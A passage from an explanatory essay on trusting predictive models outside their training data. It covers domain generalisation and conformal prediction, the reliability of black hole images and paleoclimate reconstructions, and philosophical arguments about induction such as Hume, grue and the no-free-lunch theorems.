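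On the coloured digits, the problem IRM was supposed to solve, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the choice of hidden environment. When the researchers instead chose the settings using labels from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can work, but in this comparison it needed those labels to find the right settings, because held-out data from the training environments favour the settings that make most use of colour.

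Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *ERM++* (2023) reports that a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all the recent methods on the same collections. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a 2021 language study in which IRM added little. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no training objective was significantly better overall than the ordinary one. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that could have been due to chance.

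These are averages, and a user with one new region may care more about the worst case. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. One has a 30% error rate in every domain, while the other has no errors in half the domains and a 50% error rate in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error rate is lower, at 25%. The usual collections can't show which methods protect against such cases, because each has only four or six domains, as *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) points out.

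*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that ordinary training, which pools all the data, is suboptimal when the relation of output to input changes between domains, and that a model can do better by using information about the domain itself. For the maize rule, that information might be a county's climate. A developer would have to know that climate matters, or have data from enough counties to find out.

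### Intervals from past errors

A developer can try to estimate how large the errors will be instead of reducing them. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, uses past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Its coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true outcome.

Suppose a model predicts forest biomass, and its developer has 99 measured plots that were not used in training. The developer calculates the model's absolute error on each plot and sorts the errors. If the 90th smallest is 40 tonnes, a new prediction of 150 tonnes gets an interval of 110 to 190 tonnes. If the new plot is exchangeable with the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the plot's true biomass.

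This guarantee holds for any model, though a bad one gets wide intervals. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains that most of the theory follows from a few basic facts about exchangeability. The 90% is an average over all plots, so if a tenth of the forest is on mountains, the intervals could miss the true value on every mountain plot and still reach 90% overall.

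In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to covariate shift by giving each old error its importance weight. The new plot also gets a weight, and its unknown error is treated as infinitely large. The interval must be wide enough to account for 90% of the total weight. If each of the 99 old plots has a weight of 1 and the new plot has a weight of more than 11, the new plot has over 10% of the total, and the interval becomes infinite. This is a useful warning that the old data contain too little information about the new plot. But the warning depends only on inputs, so the intervals can still be far too narrow if the relation of output to input has changed.

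*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, extends the method to data that may have changed in other ways. The user fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent years more weight than old ones. If α is the permitted share of misses, the guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ.

Here wᵢ is old case i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the joint distributions of the errors before and after case i and the new case swap places. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is 0 and the original guarantee holds. If the weighted sum is 0.05, a 90% interval covers at least 85% of outcomes.

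Because dᵢ depends on the errors, new coordinates don't weaken the guarantee if the model's errors have the same distribution there as before. Checking this requires outcomes from the new place. If the errors there are completely different, the sum can approach 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 that needs no assumption about how the data change. The forecaster uses a working miss rate, a, to set the width of each interval, and updates it after every outcome:

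new a = old a + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers a from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 0.105, which narrows the next one slightly.

The guarantee comes from adding up these updates. When a is 0 or less, the interval is infinite and can't miss, and when a is 1 or more, it is empty and must miss. This keeps a between −0.05 and 1.05. After T forecasts, the average miss rate differs from 10% by exactly (first a − last a)/(γT), which can't exceed 19/T. This limit is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, but 63 points after 30.

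A weather forecaster learns the outcomes within days and can collect 1,000 of them fairly quickly. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many of the misses could fall in the same stormy week. The method also stops updating when outcomes stop arriving, so it can't adapt a forecast 30 years ahead or a map of soil that nobody will sample.

### Whole regions as single cases

The human assumption is about regions and periods, so past regions and periods are the natural evidence for it. Suppose a developer has tested a finished model in ten regions, and an eleventh is exchangeable with them. The model's error in the eleventh is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, so there is a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, that it will be worse than in all ten. The ten results can't show how much worse. Even if the model did well in all ten, it could still fail in as many as 26% of regions,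 because a model with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding in ten regions out of ten.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, bounded a model's error in a new region, or "domain", when the same observed domains must supply both the training and test data. With ten domains, they train a model on one and test it on another, for all 90 ordered pairs. Including the new domain would make 110 pairs. The new error, from training on one of the ten and testing on the new domain, is equally likely to have any rank among the 110. The largest of the 90 observed errors ranks at least 90th from the bottom, so the chance that the new error is no larger is at least 90/110, or about 82%.

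So 82% is the most that this method can guarantee with ten domains, even if the limit is the worst error yet observed. More generally, with n domains of which r serve for training, the τ-th quantile of the pooled errors is an upper limit with a probability of at least

τ(n − r)/(n + 1).

A developer who trains on one domain needs 39 domains in total to reach a 95% guarantee. Training on nine of the ten domains would probably give a better model, but the guarantee would drop to 1/11.

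The formula assumes that the old domains and the new one are independent draws from one population. Researchers often choose sites for convenience, so Andrews and colleagues also allow the new domain to come from a different population. If any kind of domain can be up to G times as common, or as rare, among targets as among the domains studied, the denominator becomes n + G². With ten domains and G = 2, the 82% falls to 64%, and with G = 3 it falls to 47%.

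They applied the method to experiments on attitudes to risk, using 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers. The models predicted the sure sum of money that a person would consider as good as a given lottery. Within most groups, flexible machine learning models were slightly more accurate than standard economic models. They then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the second group. The 81% interval for this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model with four adjustable numbers, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest.

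The difference almost disappeared when the comparison included only groups that had considered the same lotteries. The random forest's difficulty therefore seems to have come more from unfamiliar lotteries than from unfamiliar people. This is consistent with trees extrapolating poorly beyond their training data, where an economic model's formula still gives predictions.

Unlike the adaptive intervals, intervals across domains need no outcomes from the target, but they need many earlier targets with known outcomes, and those targets must have been difficult in ways similar to the new one. Thirty of the 44 groups came from a single study, so it is unclear whether each group counts as a separate draw, though treating each paper as one domain gave similar results. Periods are harder to treat this way because decades follow one another and are seldom exchangeable. Andrews and colleagues suggest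 that a developer predicting the effect of a new policy could use pairs of periods from before and after earlier policy changes, provided the pairs are independent and alike.

### Outcomes from the target

Monitoring means comparing new data with old while the model is in use. A change in how inputs relate to outcomes appears only in the model's errors, after the outcomes arrive. One test, based on conformal prediction, ranks each new error among all errors so far. If nothing has changed, each new error has about a 10% chance of ranking in the worst tenth, so the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 100,000. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* notes that tests of this type can detect a change but don't provide valid predictions afterward.

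To extend a model's reach to later periods, developers usually retrain it on recent data, assuming that the next period will resemble the latest ones. They have to decide how much of the past to keep. In the earlier case, the maize rule's error rises by one point a year. If somebody checks 100 fields each summer, averaging the last three summers gives the best estimate of next summer's error, because a single summer is too noisy. With 1,000 fields a summer, the latest summer alone gives a better estimate. Developers who receive outcomes regularly can also combine several models according to their past success.

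A small random sample from the target is often more useful than any method that does without one. Suppose a surveyor visits 100 fields chosen at random across the northern county, and the rule gets 28 wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / 200), or 13.6 percentage points, so the true error there lies between about 14% and 42%. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes narrows this to about 19% to 38%, which excludes the old 15%.

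This result requires a random choice of fields, since 100 fields along one road would give only as much information as a much smaller random sample. It doesn't depend on overlap, stable relationships or resemblance to other counties, but it applies only to that county in that summer.

The surveyor's records can help retrain the model as well as test it, but the same record shouldn't be used for both. Using 50 fields for retraining and 50 for testing widens the margin to 19 points. To judge whether retraining is worthwhile, Andrews and colleagues suggest dividing the transferred model's error by the error of the same kind of model fitted to the target. A ratio near 1 means that local data would help little, although both models could still be poor.

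Using target labels only to choose settings can help more than a new training method. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, the accuracy of ordinary training rose from 67.0% to 68.9% when they chose its settings with a fifth of the hidden domain's labels. Without such labels, the best special method beat ordinary training by 0.2 points. They note that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

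That option isn't available for every target, and the last column of the table shows what remains when no outcome will ever arrive.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed from the target | Use where no outcome is ever observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Same relation of output to input; old data cover the target's inputs | Inputs | Possible with overlap, but nobody can check the relation |
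| Invariant risk minimisation | A useful relationship holds in all training environments and in the target | None | Possible, but nobody can check the result |
| Conformal prediction | Old and new cases are exchangeable | None beyond the input for each prediction | Gives intervals, but nobody can check their coverage |
| Weighted conformal prediction | As for importance weighting | Inputs | Intervals become infinite without overlap |
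| Conformal prediction with fixed weights | Errors in the target are distributed much like past errors | None beyond the input for each prediction | Gives intervals, but the loss of coverage is unknown |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Outcomes keep arriving | Every outcome, soon after its prediction | None |
| Intervals across domains | The target is exchangeable with past domains, or differs by a known limit | None | Possible if there are many comparable domains with known outcomes |
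| Monitoring and retraining | The next period resembles recent ones | Regular outcomes | Can detect only changes in the inputs |
| Random labelled sample | The sample is random and the target stays the same afterwards | Outcomes for the sample | None |

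## What can a model show about places and times nobody can observe?

Astronomers can't travel to a black hole to check an image of it, and nobody can go back to the last ice age to measure its temperature. These are the "elsewheres" that Spelda and Stritecky worry about most. Scientists have some measurements, such as radio waves from the gas around the black hole or the oxygen in old ice. But many answers fit those measurements, and a model selects among them using what it learned from other images or from simulations.

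### Four pixels and two sums

Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightnesses a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. An instrument measures only the total for each row, and finds that a + b = 1 and c + d = 1. The image (1, 0, 1, 0), with a bright left column and a dark right one, fits these totals exactly. So does the even grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and so does every image of the form

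(½ + s, ½ − s, ½ + t, ½ − t),

with s and t anywhere between −½ and ½. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, because it works backwards from measurements to whatever produced them. It is ill-posed, because the measurements don't single out one answer.

To pick an image, a model needs a prior, which is a statement of how likely each image was before anyone measured anything. Bayes' rule combines the two:

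probability of an image given the data ∝ probability of the data given the image × prior probability of the image.

The striped image and the grey one fit the two measured sums equally well, so the first factor on the right is the same for both. If the prior makes stripes 99 times as likely as grey, stripes are still 99 times as likely after the measurement. Measuring the same two sums more precisely doesn't change this.

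Suppose a developer trains a model on simulated images, of which 99% have the stripe and 1% are grey. The model learns to output the stripe whenever both sums are 1, and it gets 99% of the held-out simulated images right. The developer can simulate a million more, which reduces Hoeffding's margin to 0.14 percentage points. If the real object is grey, the model still outputs the stripe, and every pixel is wrong by 0.5. The held-out score can't reveal this error because the held-out images came from the same simulator, and neither can comparing the output with the measurements, because the stripe fits them perfectly.

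*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a case from cosmology. Researchers trained a model on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. Given a single galaxy, it could estimate how much matter the whole universe contained to within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Testing on a second simulator revealed this problem, but it would not have revealed a mistake that both simulators shared.

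A new kind of measurement helps more than further simulations. If the instrument could also measure the left column, a + c, the result would be 2 for the stripe and 1 for the grey image. A result of 1 would rule out the stripe but not the diagonal pattern (1, 0, 0, 1).

### A picture from a few telescopes

From Earth, the glowing gas around Sagittarius A-star, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, looks about as wide as an orange on the Moon. A single radio dish would need to be about 13,000 km wide, roughly the diameter of the Earth, to show any detail in it, so astronomers link telescopes on several continents, a technique called very long baseline interferometry.

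Any image is a sum of patterns of light and dark stripes, called Fourier components. Each pair of telescopes measures the strength and position of one pattern at a time. Pairs whose telescopes are farther apart measure finer stripes. As the Earth turns, each pair's orientation towards the source changes, so the pair measures different patterns over a night.

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), the array that produced the first picture of a black hole, observed the galaxy M87 from five sites in 2017. In each scan, each of the ten pairs of sites measured two numbers, the strength and position of one pattern of stripes in the image. The best-covered night had 22 scans, which gives at most 440 numbers, while an image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 unknowns. The atmosphere also removes some of the information because it delays the signal at each site by an unknown amount. Multiplying the measurements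 around a triangle of three telescopes cancels the delays but leaves only six independent values per scan for the positions of the stripes, instead of ten.

Fish and colleagues (2016), in *Observing—and Imaging—Active Galactic Nuclei with the Event Horizon Telescope*, accept that imaging from such sparse data always needs a prior, and that the prior may bias the picture. One way to get a prior is to learn it from other pictures. CHIRP, an algorithm that Bouman, Johnson and colleagues (2015) presented in *Computational Imaging for VLBI Image Reconstruction*, learns which arrangements of brightness are common in patches of 8 by 8 pixels. It then looks for an image that fits the telescope data and whose patches are all likely. It alternates between replacing each patch with a more probable one and adjusting the whole image to fit the measurements again, adding finer detail as it goes.

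The team trained CHIRP's prior on everyday photographs, on pictures of celestial objects and on simulated black holes, then used each version to reconstruct the same test images. The results differed only slightly, which is good evidence that the content of the training pictures had little influence on them. All three priors could still share a bias, for example towards the smooth areas and clean edges that most pictures contain.

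Bouman and colleagues also published more than 5,000 sets of synthetic measurements, including a blind test set whose true images other researchers couldn't see. They deliberately included sources that look nothing like a black hole, because an algorithm for imaging black holes must be able to show when theory is wrong. In the four-pixel case, this would mean testing the model on many grey images as well as stripes.

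### Does the ring come from the data?

In 2019 the EHT collaboration published its picture of M87's black hole, which shows a bright ring about 42 microarcseconds across around a dark centre. (A microarcsecond is one 3.6-billionth of a degree.) The collaboration hadn't used CHIRP. Four teams first made images without seeing one another's results. The collaboration then compared three imaging programs under many settings. It had already tried them on synthetic data from known shapes, including a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs, and a program that turned the disc into a ring would have failed.

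None of the programs relied on simulations of black holes. According to Doboszewski and Elder, the collaboration trusted only the features that stayed the same when the program and settings changed. The ring stayed, but the exact positions of the bright spots along it varied. The picture of Sagittarius A-star, published in 2022, was harder to make because the source changes within hours. The collaboration sorted its many candidate images into four groups, one of which had no ring.

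Makoto Miyoshi and his colleagues think the rings in the black hole images are artefacts. Any sparse array of telescopes turns a single point of light into a bright peak surrounded by weaker bumps, a pattern called the point spread function, and imaging programs try to remove the bumps. In *Black hole ring images from PSF structures*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024) point out that both published ring diameters, 42 microarcseconds for M87 and about 52 for Sagittarius A-star, match the spacing of the bumps in the corresponding observations.

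An earlier reanalysis of M87, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022), reports that the ring disappeared when one of the collaboration's three programs ran without its "box", the small region where it may place light. The paper also reports getting rings of about 40 microarcseconds from simulated data of a single point. For Sagittarius A-star, *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* (2024) reports a shape stretched from east to west instead of a ring.

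The collaboration replied that its M87 images were among the most thoroughly checked ever made with linked telescopes. It cited four independent analyses that had found the ring, and two more by its own members using new techniques. *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) argues that three of the four analyses weren't really independent.

The result without the box does show that one program's ring depends on a prior, since using a box means assuming there is no light outside it. But the other programs use different assumptions. Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023) add in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* that the general-purpose programs could easily have produced many other shapes.

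Some of the evidence doesn't require a picture. The signal from M87 falls to a minimum for telescopes 3.75 billion wavelengths apart, or about 4,900 km. A thin ring 42 microarcseconds wide would produce its first minimum at that separation, but so would an evenly bright disc 67 microarcseconds wide, so the minimum alone doesn't prove there is a ring. The two shapes differ at longer separations, where the signal recovers to about 40% of its full strength for the ring but only 13% for the disc. A single measurement can therefore give the size of an assumed shape, and further measurements can test the shape.

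Later observations are a stronger check. By 2018 the array had gained a telescope in Greenland, and the image of M87 from that year's data again showed a ring of about the same diameter, with its brightest part in a different position. If gaps in the 2017 coverage had produced the first ring, the ring should have changed when the coverage did. The check is limited because most of the telescopes were the same in both years. The evidence for M87's ring is now fairly strong, but the evidence for Sagittarius A-star's is weaker because its only published image still comes from the 2017 data.

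### Learning from simulated black holes

A prior learned from simulations can add detail that a general-purpose one can't. PRIMO, the method behind Medeiros and colleagues' image, starts with more than 30,000 pictures from simulations that use Einstein's theory of gravity to model hot, magnetised gas swirling around a black hole. It finds basic patterns, called principal components, whose weighted sums can reproduce the pictures. It then adjusts the weights of 20 of these patterns until their sum fits the telescope data.

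PRIMO's image of M87 from the 2017 observations shows a ring 41.5 microarcseconds across. This diameter agrees with the earlier result, but the ring is much thinner. Its width is at most 23% of its diameter, whereas earlier methods could only limit it to below about 50%. The image is sharper partly because PRIMO blurs the final image differently and partly because it draws on simulations in which coarse and fine structure tend to occur together.

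Medeiros and colleagues also compared the range of likely weights before and after fitting. The data narrowed the range a lot for the first few patterns but hardly changed it for the later ones, as happens with stripes and grey in the four-pixel image. What the later patterns add to the picture therefore comes mostly from the prior. The team acknowledges that a faint patch below the ring looks like a feature common in simulations but isn't required by the data.

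Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* that, in tests on synthetic data, PRIMO recovered images from simulations whose settings differed significantly from those in its training set. A related version trained on random blobs could also reconstruct images of black holes, though it needed more patterns. These results make it less likely that PRIMO simply imposes a ring. But Doboszewski and Elder argue that nobody should rely on details finer than the array can resolve, because no other method can confirm them. They also don't count PRIMO as a fully independent check on the 2019 picture. PRIMO used the same observations, and its developers chose the black hole masses in the training set partly based on the 2019 result.

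In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope*, Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to estimate a black hole's properties from the telescope data without first making an image. On held-out simulations, the typical error was about 10% for Sagittarius A-star and 0.3% for M87. On the real data, the networks estimated that Sagittarius A-star spins at 80% to 90% of the maximum rate and that M87's black hole spins at 50% to 94%, with its gas orbiting in the opposite direction.

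The networks' uncertainty was larger on the real data than on the held-out simulations. Janssen and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulations leave out some physics or some combinations of properties. For example, the simulated gas is pure hydrogen and doesn't cool by giving off radiation. For M87, the network's estimate of a setting that controls how hot the electrons are was 160, the highest value in the training data, so the real value could be higher.

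The EHT collaboration had already tested simulations of Sagittarius A-star against 11 observed facts, such as its size and how much its brightness varies. None ultimately passed all 11 tests. Two of the standard simulations passed the nine that didn't involve variability. Six unconventional ones passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the collaboration ran them for longer. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the real black hole probably falls outside the range of current simulations. The 10% error on held-out simulations is therefore a poor guide to the error on the real object.

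Janssen and colleagues' other experiments show how much the answer depends on the simulator. They trained one network on black holes that don't rotate and obey a different theory of gravity. For Sagittarius A-star, its estimates of the black hole's orientation and electrons were close to those of the main networks, even though every black hole in its training set had no spin. Another network, trained on simulated black holes that could have an electric charge as well as a spin, failed to recover either one, even from simulated data. The team attributes the failure on spin to charge and spin having similar effects. So the spin estimate relies on assuming that the charge is negligible. That assumption comes from physics rather than the network, and most astrophysicists would accept it because a charged black hole should quickly attract the opposite charge.

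Two equally good networks for Sagittarius A-star, which differed only in how long they had trained, gave different directions for the gas's rotation. Janssen's team chose between them using observations from other instruments. Several other studies also favour a black hole spin above 50% of the maximum, but some find that the gas orbits against the spin, while Janssen's networks indicate that it orbits with the spin.

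The astrophysicist Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, told Live Science that he was sympathetic to the work but that "artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure". The doubts in that report are about the quality of the telescope data, some of which scientists had considered too noisy to use. To deal with this, Janssen's team trained the networks on simulated noise and calibration errors. This works only if the real errors resemble the simulated ones.

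### Trees, ice and past temperatures

Scientists who study ancient climates also work backwards from traces, using them as proxies for missing measurements. Trees near the cold limit of their range grow wider or denser rings in warm summers, and ice keeps a chemical record of the temperature when its snow fell. To convert a proxy into degrees, scientists calibrate it against thermometer readings from the period that has both, usually the past 100 to 170 years. They test the conversion on some years left out of the calibration, then apply it to centuries without thermometers.

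The formula that scores best on modern years can be the wrong one for past centuries. Suppose a tree's growth and the summer temperature are both measured in degrees above or below normal, and growth equals temperature plus noise that varies as much as the temperature does. The formula with the lowest squared error then multiplies growth by 0.5, because half of any unusual growth is noise on average. Its R² on held-out modern years is 0.5. If a past century was 1°C colder, the noise averages out over the 100 years and growth averages −1, so the formula gives −0.5°C and misses half of the cooling. Using growth without the multiplier gives the correct −1°C, but its R² on the modern years is 0.

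Scientists can find this sort of mistake by testing a reconstruction method on a climate simulation, where the true temperatures are known. They take a simulation that covers a thousand years, add noise to its temperatures to create artificial tree rings, and hide the rest of the simulation. They then reconstruct the temperatures and compare them with the simulated ones. In 2004, Hans von Storch and colleagues used such a test to argue that a common type of reconstruction understated slow temperature swings, though others disputed by how much. The test can include only the faults that its designers think of. If every artificial tree responds to temperature in the same way for the whole thousand years, the test can't show what happens to a reconstruction when real trees start responding differently.

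In 1998, Keith Briffa and colleagues reported that tree growth at many sites in the far north had followed summer temperatures until about the middle of the twentieth century, then fallen behind as thermometers showed further warming. Researchers call this the divergence problem. A temperature reconstruction calibrated on the earlier decades would have underestimated the later warmth, and we know this only because thermometers recorded it.

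The cause is still uncertain. Suggestions include drought, weaker sunlight due to air pollution, and the statistical methods that remove the effect of a tree's age. If trees respond less once summers get warm enough, their rings may also understate warm periods centuries ago, but if modern pollution is responsible, the older part of the record may be sound. Many trees, especially farther south, don't show the divergence, so researchers can compare the two groups in earlier centuries.

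Reconstructions of this kind rely on uniformitarianism, the assumption that the same processes were at work in the past as today. In its broadest form, this means that physics and chemistry haven't changed, which few scientists doubt. A calibration relies on a much narrower assumption, that the relation between, say, ring density and temperature has stayed the same. Changes in rainfall, sunlight or the seasons can alter that relation even though the laws of physics don't change. This is concept shift caused by an input that nobody recorded.

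In Greenland, for example, a relation measured across today's ice sheet did not hold over time. Snow that falls in colder conditions contains less of a heavy form of oxygen. Scientists measured how this varies between warmer and colder parts of the ice sheet, then used the relation to estimate past temperature changes. Ice also conducts heat so slowly that the deep ice is still cold from the last ice age, and temperatures measured down a borehole give a separate estimate. In the 1990s, studies by Kurt Cuffey and others found that central Greenland had warmed roughly twice as much since the coldest part of the ice age as the oxygen relation implied. A likely reason is that little snow fell in the ice-age winters, so the ice formed mainly from snow that fell in milder seasons.

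Machine learning can replace the simple calibration with a more flexible one. Spelda and Stritecky describe models that learn to reconstruct past climates from noisy proxies, from simulations, or from both. Training on simulations avoids the limits of the short thermometer record, since developers can generate as many examples as they want from a simulated ice age. But the model then takes its prior from the simulator, as PRIMO does. And if the formulas that turn simulated temperatures into artificial proxies use today's relations between temperature and proxies, the model will apply those relations to the past.

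### How much agreement is worth

When scientists can't check a result against the true answer, they look for agreement between different lines of evidence. The value of that agreement depends on whether all the lines of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of three imaging programs has a 10% chance of producing a false ring. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three produce one is 0.1%. If the false rings come from gaps in the data that all three programs use, the chance could be as high as 10%. This is why Miyoshi's critics and defenders argue about whether the supporting analyses were independent.

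The same applies to climate proxies. Researchers can leave out a lake core, reconstruct the climate from the other records, and check whether the result fits the core. This can expose a badly dated core or a faulty site, but not an error common to all the records. Shared errors don't average out across records, just as they don't across many fields in one region. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as borehole temperatures, can therefore help more than adding tree rings from another hundred trees.

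Changing the prior tests whether the data determine the result. If the result stays the same under very different priors, as the ring's diameter did when PRIMO replaced the general-purpose programs, the data probably determine it. If the result changes, the data don't determine it, and the uncertainty is at least as large as the differences between the results. The true answer may still lie outside the range of results if none of the priors allows for it.

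Separate instruments are most useful when they rely on different physics. Astronomers had estimated the mass of M87's black hole from the motions of nearby stars before the EHT measured its ring, and the two methods agree. An estimate from the motions of gas disagrees with both. Agreement between two of the three estimates isn't decisive, but the star and ring methods share little that could make them both wrong in the same direction.

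The best test of a model is whether it correctly predicts an observation before anyone makes it. PRIMO's thin ring is effectively such a prediction. The Black Hole Explorer, a proposed orbiting telescope, could test it by measuring finer detail than any array on the ground. Scientists can also test reconstructions of ancient climates, because they can still collect new evidence even though the weather itself is gone. Before they drill a lake bed or an ice sheet, they can publish what their reconstruction implies the core will contain.

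## Can the uniformity assumption be justified?

Every check in the previous section relies on something staying the same. Borehole temperatures are evidence about the ice age only if ice conducted heat then as it does now. People who apply the maize rule to a new county or another summer make the same kind of assumption. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about whether such assumptions can be justified, and their best answers have different implications for when to trust a model somewhere new.

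### Hume's circle

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem in 1739. The maize rule has worked every July so far, but logic alone can't establish that it will work next July, because there is no contradiction in a July when the green fields turn out to be wheat. It would be circular to argue from experience that this assumption will probably turn out right because similar ones usually have, since that argument also reasons from past cases to a new one.

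Gerhard Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, repeats an example of Wesley Salmon's that shows how weak the circular argument is. A counter-inductivist predicts the opposite of what induction predicts. This method has failed in the past, but by its own logic those failures are a reason to expect it to succeed next time. Induction and counter-induction can therefore both support themselves, so self-support doesn't count in favour of either.

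Probability theory doesn't remove the circularity. A learner who updates by Bayes' rule has to start from a prior, and Schurz notes that for any finite amount of evidence, some prior prevents learning from it. Spelda and Stritecky make a similar point about the guarantees of machine learning. Hoeffding's inequality assumes i.i.d. data, conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, and invariant risk minimisation assumes a stable relationship. Anyone who claims that one of these assumptions holds for an unobserved target is already assuming the uniformity in question.

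Hume's argument applies equally to predictions about the next field in the old county and predictions about a field on another continent, so it can't explain why the second kind is plainly riskier. A justification that helps someone decide where to use a model would have to distinguish the two.

### Green and grue

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, because the date hasn't arrived, also grue. These observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colours for emeralds after that date.

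Someone who grants that the future will resemble the past still has to say in what respects. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes this choice as one that comes before induction and can't be justified by it.

One such rival to the maize rule classifies fields above the cut-off as maize in the old county and as wheat everywhere else. It makes the same predictions as the original rule on the 200 held-out fields, so it has the same 15% error, and no further test in that county could distinguish the two. Although it looks absurd, it may well be the better rule for some fields in the north, where wheat is still green in July.

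Rival models can also arise without anyone designing them to differ. For example, the predictions of Shen and Meinshausen's neural networks agreed only within the range of their training data.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss such rivals for being more complicated, because complexity depends on the vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue before the date and green from then on, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", since green things are grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Developers face a practical version of this problem when they choose inputs. A relation between humidity and cloud that is simple in terms of relative humidity can look complicated in grams of vapour. The reason for preferring relative humidity came from physics, not from a general preference for simplicity.

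### No free lunch

The "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, seem to express these doubts mathematically. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with a person who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three mornings, there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. A learning algorithm must specify a guess for each of the seven sequences the person might have seen before a breakfast (one with no days, two with one day and four with two). Each guess has two options, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible algorithms.

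An algorithm that always guesses "tasty" is right every time in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is always wrong in one. The other 127 algorithms, including one that always predicts the opposite of the day before, have the same counts. Averaged over the eight histories, every algorithm is wrong half the time.

Developers use cross-validation to pick the model with the best held-out score, whereas anti-cross-validation picks the one with the worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that anti-cross-validation does as well as cross-validation unless someone assumes something about how the problems a developer may face relate to the algorithms being compared.

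The average gives every history the same weight, which makes each morning like the toss of a fair coin. After ten tasty breakfasts, the chance of an eleventh is still 50%. If instead every long-run share of tasty mornings, from 0 to 100%, were equally likely at the start, that chance would be 11/12, or about 92%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting every history equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it's no surprise that no algorithm learns.

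Wolpert replies that as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so the two still tie when averaged over all weightings. But this average gives every weighting equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no more reason to accept that than to accept the original uniformity assumption. They put the burden of proof on Wolpert, which seems fair, because his critics don't have to show that the world favours learning in order to reject an argument that assumes it doesn't.

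A weaker claim still holds, which is that no algorithm that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other algorithm does well. In one textbook version, if the training set covers at most half of the possible inputs, then for every algorithm there is a situation in which its expected error is at least 25% while another algorithm makes no errors. The odd and even plots along the road were a similar case.

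Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard algorithms need a set of permitted rules as well as data. For empirical risk minimisation, the set might be all cut-offs on greenness. Theorists can prove that, with enough i.i.d. data, the algorithm will find a cut-off nearly as good as the best one. This gives a reason to minimise training error rather than maximise it, and to choose the model with the best cross-validation score rather than the worst. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a model-relative justification. There is no absolute justification, which would show that a set of rules works well whenever anything does.

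This explains how learning theory and the no-free-lunch theorems can both be right, but it is less helpful to someone taking a model north. Learning theory's guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the data, so it doesn't show that any cut-off is good in the new county. Showing that requires some knowledge of the north.

### Local facts

The philosopher of science John Norton argues that all induction rests on this kind of knowledge. According to his "material theory", first published in 2003, facts about the particular subject make an inference from old cases to new ones a good one, and no general rule does.

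Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* adapts one of Norton's examples. A chemist finds that a sample of some salt has a certain crystal form and infers that all samples of the salt have it. A single sample is enough because each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, a fact known as Haüy's principle. Nothing similar holds for the greenness of wheat in July, so one wheat field with a greenness of 0.28 is poor evidence about wheat in general.

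A good inference of this kind doesn't need a record of past success. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, cites Norton's account of Marie Curie, who inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. A weakened version of Haüy's principle supported her inference, although nobody yet had a record of successful predictions made this way.

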